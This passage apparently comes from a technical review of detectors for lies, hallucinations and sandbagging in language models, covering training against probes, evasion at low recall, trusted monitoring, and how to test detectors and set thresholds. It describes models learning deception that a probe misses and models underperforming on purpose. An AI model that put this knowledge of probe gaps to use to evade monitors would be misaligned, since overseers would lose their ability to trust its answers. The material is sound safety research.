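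*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides better evidence that making models more persuasive can make them less accurate. Training chat models with a reward model for persuasiveness made them 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Some of the model's fabrications were deceptive and others were hallucinations, so a detector built for lies would cover only some of them. The researchers improved both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness by combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting point for training, and a reward that also accounted for how the model persuades.

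These two results concern how often models state falsehoods, not how well detectors catch them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did test a detector, semantic entropy. They compared five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after ordinary post-training, which includes training on preferences. After post-training, errors to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, because the trained models often repeated the same wrong answer. Obeso and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both obtained a much higher AUROC for semantic entropy, about 0.7, so the size of the fall probably depends on the questions and on which answers the researchers sampled.

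Training can also make errors easier to detect. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to answer questions barely raised their accuracy but made their wrong answers easier to catch with detectors based on confidence or consistency. Post-training that doesn't involve a detector can therefore make an uncertainty score better or worse at catching errors, so users have to measure the effect.

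### Putting a lie detector into the labelling

The most thorough experiments on training with a detector come from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied SOLiD ("scalable oversight via lie detectors"), a procedure meant for developers who can afford expert reviewers for only some of their data.

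They built a collection of about 65,000 examples called DolusChat. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply admits the incident and the other denies it. The researchers trained a probe on a small labelled part of the data and ran it on the rest. Answers that the probe flagged went to a trusted reviewer who preferred the truth. Unflagged answers went to a cheap reviewer who preferred the lie. A fixed rule stood in for both reviewers, giving each answer a reward r:

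| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 |
| True answer | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

The chance that the lie wins a comparison with the true answer is

exp(r of the lie) / (exp(r of the lie) + exp(r of the true answer))

A lie had about a 73% chance of being preferred in a comparison if the probe missed it and 12% if the probe flagged it. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the chatbot against it. This procedure leaves an incentive to lie, because a lie that passes the probe still gets the highest reward.

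### What decides between honesty and evasion

The probe's recall mattered most. When recall was below roughly 70% to 75%, models trained with a method called GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. When recall was 95%, one such model lied in 8% of its answers.

The rewards alone do not explain why the models lied so often at a recall of 70%. A model that lied without regard to the probe would earn an average of 2 − 3 × recall. That is −0.1 at 70% recall, and it exceeds the reward for telling the truth only when recall is below one third. The models must therefore have learned to favour the lies that the probe missed. This is the same kind of selection as in the worked example, with an added reward for falsehood.

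A reward model can teach a model to evade the detector only if it has enough missed lies to learn from. Of 60,000 lies, a probe with 70% recall misses 18,000, while one with 99% recall misses 600. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise information about the rewards, to imitate a more capable reward model, the detector recall needed to produce an honest model rose from about 60% to about 75%. This suggests that detectors may need higher recall as reward models become more capable.

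How much a model explored during training also affected how often it lied. Under GRPO, a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns which ones the reward model scores highly. DPO, another training method, uses a fixed set of answers, so the model gets no such feedback. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector recall.

The third condition was how far training allowed the model to drift. GRPO maximises

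reward − β × KL

where KL measures how much the model's choice of words differs from that of a reference model, and β sets the price of differing. With a recall of about 70%, a low β gave a model that told undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a high β brought lying close to zero. With a recall of about 90%, β made much less difference. This protection depends on having a fairly honest model to stay close to, and the original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers.

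Even the evasive models' lies remained partly detectable. When the researchers trained a model with a probe whose recall was 57%, 93% of the model's answers were lies, and almost all of those lies scored below the probe's threshold. But many scored well above typical true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

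In June 2026, FAR.AI published a larger study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. It applied SOLiD to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and to smaller Qwen models, and kept drift from the reference model about the same for all of them. With the probe set to 99% recall during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

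An answer counts as undetected here if it scores below a strict threshold, which in the earlier study corresponded to a recall of about 80%. The 14% can therefore include lies that the probe would have flagged at the threshold used in training. The researchers had the resources for only one run of the largest model, but the trend at high recall was significant without that run.

Better detection explains only part of the fall. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often by making up content, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. The researchers' own analysis suggests that the larger models' more honest starting point contributed about as much to the fall as the reward model did. At a recall of 80% or less, larger reward models became better at favouring undetected lies. The result is still encouraging because greater capability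 did not make evasion more common overall.

The researchers also trained probes on the MASK benchmark and on a small set of simple facts, then used them to label DolusChat. These probes led to about as little undetected deception as the original probe, but they flagged many more honest answers. The table shows the false positive rates at 90% recall, from FAR.AI's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

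| Probe trained on | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple facts | 14% | not tested |

Training the probe on other models' text caused a similar problem. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama model on its own answers but kept a probe trained on other models' text, the probe flagged more than half of the true answers at high recall. Each false alarm sends a true answer to an expensive reviewer, so this many false alarms defeat the purpose of the procedure.

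A cheaper version rejects flagged answers instead of sending them to a reviewer. It did about as well, even with a false positive rate of around 50%. The earlier study found some sign of more lying when false alarms affected the reward this way, but the later study did not reproduce that result.

The probe also missed most of the lies that models told without being instructed to deceive. It flagged only 9% of them for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers do not consider the probe broken, because these lies were subtle and some disclosed nearly as much as the true answer. But selection favours such lies, and they were too rare to reduce overall recall much. On the smaller model's test set, a probe that caught every instructed lie and 9% of the spontaneous ones would have a recall of 92%, which meets Cundy and Gleave's recommendation of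 more than 90%. They had also recommended strong limits on drift and a separate monitor that plays no part in training.

Both studies made the task easier than real training. Every comparison paired a true answer with a lie, simulated reviewers followed a fixed rule, and the conversation always contained the information needed to recognise the lie. Neither study used the probe's score directly as a reward. *Scaling Trends* cites other work in which rewarding models this way led them to hide deception from the probe, although a strong enough limit on drift prevented this.

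### A hallucination probe as the reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, put probes directly into the reward and found little sign of evasion. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. One pair of probes picked out claims that were probably hallucinated. The model then had to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct each claim, and another pair of probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its score just by changing its own activations.

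The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Most of the reduction came from correcting claims as the model wrote, and only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own. Answers contained almost as many checkable claims as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the reduction did not come from saying less. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections when run on the trained model's activations.

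Prasad and colleagues conclude that giving good corrections was easier to learn than fooling the probes, but add that this might change with more training. The model could always earn a reward honestly by withdrawing a claim, even if it didn't know the right answer. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. If training had favoured falsehoods that Gemini cannot recognise, the evaluation would have missed them too.

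### Training with one detector and checking with another

In principle, a second detector keeps its recall if its gaps differ from the first detector's. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong dates and 80% of misattributed quotations. Its recall starts at 80%, compared with 90% for the first detector, the one in the worked example. After one round of selection against the first detector, the second still catches 80% of the surviving falsehoods, while the first catches 67.5%. If the second detector had the same gaps as the first, its recall would fall too.

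Experiments on this point are indirect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* trained a new probe on the activations of each finished model, and the new probe missed about as much deception as the old one. This rules out the possibility that the old probe was merely out of date, but both probes used the same design and source of examples, so they probably shared some gaps.

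A language model that read the whole conversation caught lies that the probe missed, but it needed careful instructions to catch the less obvious ones. GPT-4o labelled 57.5% of one trained model's answers deceptive with a simple prompt and 74% with a stricter one. A person reviewed the 33 answers that GPT-4o labelled differently under the two prompts and judged 28 of them deceptive, mostly because they left out or played down something important.

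The probes that Prasad and colleagues used to find hallucinations were not part of the reward. After training, they still had a precision of 0.85 to 0.88 and a recall of 0.56 to 0.61. Their earlier AUROC of 0.94 on validation data was measured under different conditions, so it is unclear whether training reduced their recall.

### Whether good transfer protects against selection

If a detector works well on a new model's natural errors, its average recall, R, is high on that model. The effect of selection also depends on how much the catch rate varies between falsehoods, which a single score per model doesn't measure. If the detector in the worked example were tested on five new models with the same mix of errors, its recall would be 90% on each, but it would still be weak on quotations in all five.

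Some of these gaps are predictable. A detector tends to pass a false claim that its reading model also treats as true, so training against the detector would favour misconceptions that the reading and writing models share. Detectors have also worked better on new authors than on new subjects or new kinds of lie, which suggests that their catch rates vary considerably. The results on model organisms do not show what training against a detector would do, because researchers trained those models without pressure from one.

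Detectors also often have modest recall at a usable threshold. Obeso and colleagues' best detectors caught about 70% of hallucinated details at a 10% false positive rate. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models trained with a probe of about that recall could become mostly deceptive. The recall needed to avoid a similar result with hallucinations may be quite different, because those experiments used lies and a reviewer who preferred them.

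A better reason for optimism about natural errors is that a model lacking a fact can learn to leave it out or answer "I don't know". Training against a detector that recognises missing knowledge would reward this. Selection then removes errors as long as the rest of the training does not penalise such answers. If reviewers mark down "I don't know" and reward confident guesses, selection with the same detector favours guesses that pass it.

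## How to test whether a detector will hold on a new model

If a lie detector scores well when one model wrote the lies and another wrote the honest answers, it could be recognising either falsehood or which model wrote each answer. Two other comparisons can distinguish these explanations.

| Comparison | AUROC if the detector recognises falsehood | AUROC if it recognises the writer |
|---|---|---|
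| Lies by one model, honest text by another | High | High |
| Lies and honest text by the same model | High | About 0.5 |
| Honest text by one model, honest text by another | About 0.5 | Far from 0.5 |

### A lie detector that recognised models

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports all three comparisons for sandbagging. The detector was a probe trained on embeddings of deceptive and honest text, so it had no access to the writing model's activations. It caught 89% of the deceptive text (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model.

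The probe's collapse in the same-model test suggests that it had relied mostly on recognising which model wrote the text, but the same-model lies might also have been subtler, or the threshold might have been wrong for them. Comparing honest text from different models makes those other explanations much less likely. The probe separated the models with high accuracy even though none of the text contained lies, so it must have been responding to differences between the models.

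Embeddings carry a lot of information about which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on embedding models identified the source model with high accuracy, even when the words were shuffled. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. But the classifiers were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing texts that one model produced with different sampling settings. A same-model test therefore removes most of this cue, though an instruction to underperform can still change a model's style.

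An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging is in the same-model situation, because all the text comes from that model. For this case, the researchers tried a method called cross-context consistency, which caught 67% of the deceptive text at a false positive rate of 5%. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues describe it in *Same Question, Different Lies*. The auditor asks the same question in several wordings, turns the answers into embeddings and averages the distances between them. For two embeddings u and v, the distance is

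1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The method needs no training examples. It is based on the idea that a model that lacks an ability fails in the same way each time, while one that is pretending to lack it has to choose its mistakes each time, and those choices are inconsistent.

Checking for consistency across contexts relies on the questionable assumption that a model's honest mistakes stay the same. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai when it was guessing, not sandbagging. An auditor using this check could therefore mistake an honest guesser for a sandbagger, and would miss a sandbagging model that always made the same mistake.

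### A test procedure

Lin and colleagues recommend using same-model pairs, controlling for correctness, and comparing honest text with honest text. Other failures of falsehood detectors suggest further steps.

| Step | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Hold out a whole model family | The detector works on new models, when it has only been tested on close relatives of old ones |
| 2. Take true and false items from the same model | The detector separates true from false, when it separates writers |
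| 3. Compare honest text by different models | The detector ignores who wrote a text |
| 4. Hold correctness, length and style fixed | The detector finds lies, when it finds wrong, long or unusually worded answers |
| 5. Test on natural errors | Success on requested falsehoods will carry over to ordinary use |
| 6. Run a plain prompted judge on the same items | The detector's training or access to activations explains its success |
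| 7. Freeze the threshold before testing | Users will get the recall that the researcher found by adjusting the threshold afterwards |

Withholding a whole model family is a stricter test than withholding a single model, which may leave close relatives in the training data. RAGTruth's six models include three sizes of Llama 2 and two GPT models, so a relative usually remained when Rathmayr and colleagues and Itkin each withheld one model. The difference can be large for detectors of machine-written text. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that the share of machine text these detectors caught fell by an average of 0.01 on other models in the same family, but by 0.62 on other families.

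The held-out family should also resemble the models people will use the detector on. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes a detector trained on two families of open models, with extra measures to stop it relying on either one. Its AUROC was 0.873 on a third open family but 0.795 on closed models. A company checking a closed model would have overestimated the detector's performance if it had relied on the open-model result.

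To separate the effect of which model wrote a text from the effect of whether the text is false, researchers should calculate a score for each writing model before averaging, because pooling the texts lets differences in error rates affect the result. To compare scores on honest text, they should give every model the same questions and keep only answers known to be true or honest. Otherwise, a sound hallucination detector could score one model's text higher because it contains more errors.

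A sandbagging model gives wrong answers on purpose, so a program that flags any wrong answer can look like a lie detector. Lin and colleagues found this problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's output is. Suspicion correlated with correctness at −0.66, meaning that wrong answers tended to get higher suspicion ratings. A lie detector's test set should therefore include honest mistakes among the honest items. This control does not apply to hallucination detectors, which are supposed to flag wrong answers.

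Even when the answers are identical, a detector can pick up clues from the questions. In EleutherAI's test with identical denials of knowledge, when either the judge or Gemma didn't know an answer, the other also didn't know it about 96% of the time, compared with a base rate of roughly 23%. Running the detector on the questions alone shows how much of its score comes from them.

Answer length is hard to control for because its effect can reverse between models. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a correlation between perplexity and answer length of 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral. Researchers can pair true and false answers of similar length, or calculate the AUROC within narrow length ranges.

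Anyone testing a detector also has to check that the labels don't depend on answer length. Many earlier studies labelled an answer false if it shared too few words with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed that test, whether or not they were accurate. On one set of Mistral's answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with these labels, but 0.584 when a language model labelled the answers by meaning.

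To test whether style affects a detector's scores, researchers could adapt the compression audit by Ricker and colleagues. They would reword true and false answers without changing their meaning, then check whether both sets of scores move in the same direction.

**Natural errors.** A test set that mixes natural and requested falsehoods can hide a failure on the natural ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.98. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test were spontaneous. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every honest answer and guessed on the spontaneous ones would score

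(2,806 × 1 + 122 × 0.5) / 2,928 = 0.979

A probe could therefore reach the headline figure while failing completely on spontaneous lies, and this probe did detect them poorly. To check whether unusual scenarios were responsible, the researchers measured how often a deceptive response scored above the truthful response to the same scenario, and the probe still did poorly.

A baseline such as a prompted judge shows how hard a test set is. In Aletheia's Quest, the organisers' simple judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 on one validation set and 0.556 on the other. A new detector that scored 0.961 on the first set would not have improved on the judge.

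The judge should be tested fairly. Hopkins and colleagues found that the AUROC of an untrained Gemma model ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the prompt. Researchers should choose the prompt's wording using separate data and keep the judge from seeing any instruction to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did by removing the system prompt.

They should also report the judge's result separately for each model whose answers it judged. On prompted lies about trivia, GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 for Kimi K2.6 but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, where the Apollo probe did much better, at 0.84. Llama 3.3 doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so the judge probably had little evidence that a wrong answer was a lie rather than a mistake.

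### Why a good AUROC is not enough

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for honest statements and mean 2.5 for lies, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest statements. The table shows what happens if a new model's style moves all the scores down or up by 1.

| | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 57% | 1% |
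| New model, all scores 1 lower | 0.96 | 20% | 0.04% |
| New model, all scores 1 higher | 0.96 | 88% | 9.2% |

The gap in scores between lies and honest statements stays at 2.5, so the AUROC doesn't change. But on the lower-scoring model, lies score 1.5 on average, so the detector misses four lies in five.

A researcher could find the problem before collecting any lies from the new model by comparing the detector's scores on honest text from both models. In this example, the AUROC for that comparison would be 0.76 instead of 0.5. A detector can fail this test and still separate each model's lies from its own honest text, so the researcher also needs the same-model result.

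The Aletheia's Quest baselines include a probe that had an AUROC of 0.950 on a Qwen model's statements but a balanced accuracy of 0.635. On the same validation set, its AUROC was 0.812 for Gemma and 0.475 for Nemotron, so no threshold would have helped much for Nemotron.

A detector with a high AUROC can also have modest recall even when its threshold is sound. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents against a requirement, fixed in advance, to catch at least 80% of cases at false positive limits of both 5% and 10%. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. The researchers had set its thresholds cautiously so that the limits would hold on new data. On another data set, a less cautious threshold meant to allow 10% false positives caught 81% of cases but flagged 11.4% of the harmless ones. More data for setting the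 threshold didn't solve the problem, because the scores of the two groups overlapped too much.

A researcher can freeze the threshold in two ways. Keeping the old threshold tests whether the detector works on a new model without adjustment. Setting a new threshold on the new model's honest statements, kept separate from the test set, measures how well the detector works after a simple adjustment. In the example, this would restore recall to 57% without any labelled lies, but it takes many honest statements. If 10 of 1,000 score above a threshold, the 95% interval for the false positive rate still runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

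Small details of the calculation can matter as much as the choice of data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match that performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages on honest responses. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all responses. After the correction, the share of lies it caught on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

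Short responses could produce such a drop. If 98 of 100 honest responses have 200 tokens that each score 0.1, and the other two have 5 tokens that each score 0.6, the ten high-scoring tokens make up only 0.05% of the pool. A threshold just above 0.1 would therefore flag fewer than 1% of tokens, but it would flag 2% of responses, twice the intended rate. To flag no more than 1% of responses, the threshold would have to be above 0.6, and the detector would then miss any lie with an average score of 0.5.

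### How many falsehoods a test needs

If a detector catches k of n labelled falsehoods, the natural estimate of recall is p = k/n. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate when the sample is small. In their simulations with 100 items, this nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to nothing when a detector catches every falsehood, as if the result were certain. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval,

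(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table gives this interval for a detector that catches 70% of the falsehoods in the test.

| Labelled falsehoods | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% |

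About 200 falsehoods are enough to estimate recall to within six or seven percentage points, which is adequate for most decisions about whether to use a detector. Halving that margin requires about four times as many falsehoods.

A large drop in recall is much easier to notice. In the threshold example, recall fell from 57% to 20%. With 30 falsehoods from each model, the detector would typically catch 17 from the old model and 6 from the new one, giving recall intervals of 39% to 73% and 10% to 37%. A researcher could start with 30 and continue to 200 only if the detector has not obviously failed.

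These figures assume that the falsehoods are independent. Errors in the same long answer often aren't, because they concern the same subject and the detector may catch or miss them together. If each answer contributes five errors and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, the effective sample size is

200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 91

Two hundred errors from 40 answers would then provide only as much information as about 91 independent errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped items gives unreliable confidence intervals in small samples, so taking one error from each of many answers is better.

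A larger sample doesn't fix wrong labels. When Cooney and colleagues had a model review one part of Liars' Bench, its judgments differed from the labels on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The reviewing model may have been wrong in some cases, but if 34% of the labelled lies really were honest answers, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of about 66%, and more examples would only narrow the confidence interval around that figure.

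A precise result for one new model is also weak evidence of how a detector will do on the next. Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on prompted lies ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across models, even though they trained it separately on each one. With a fixed labelling budget, a researcher who wants to know how a detector does on new models in general learns more from labelling 50 falsehoods from each of four model families than 200 from one.

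The less often a model is wrong, the more answers a researcher has to label to find enough false ones. At GPT-4's 9.3% rate of unsupported content in RAGTruth, the researcher would have to check about 2,150 answers to find 200 false ones. At the error rate of the NeurIPS reviews used to test HalluPeer, it would take about 11,600 reviews. Checking only the items the detector flags isn't enough, because recall also depends on the falsehoods it missed.
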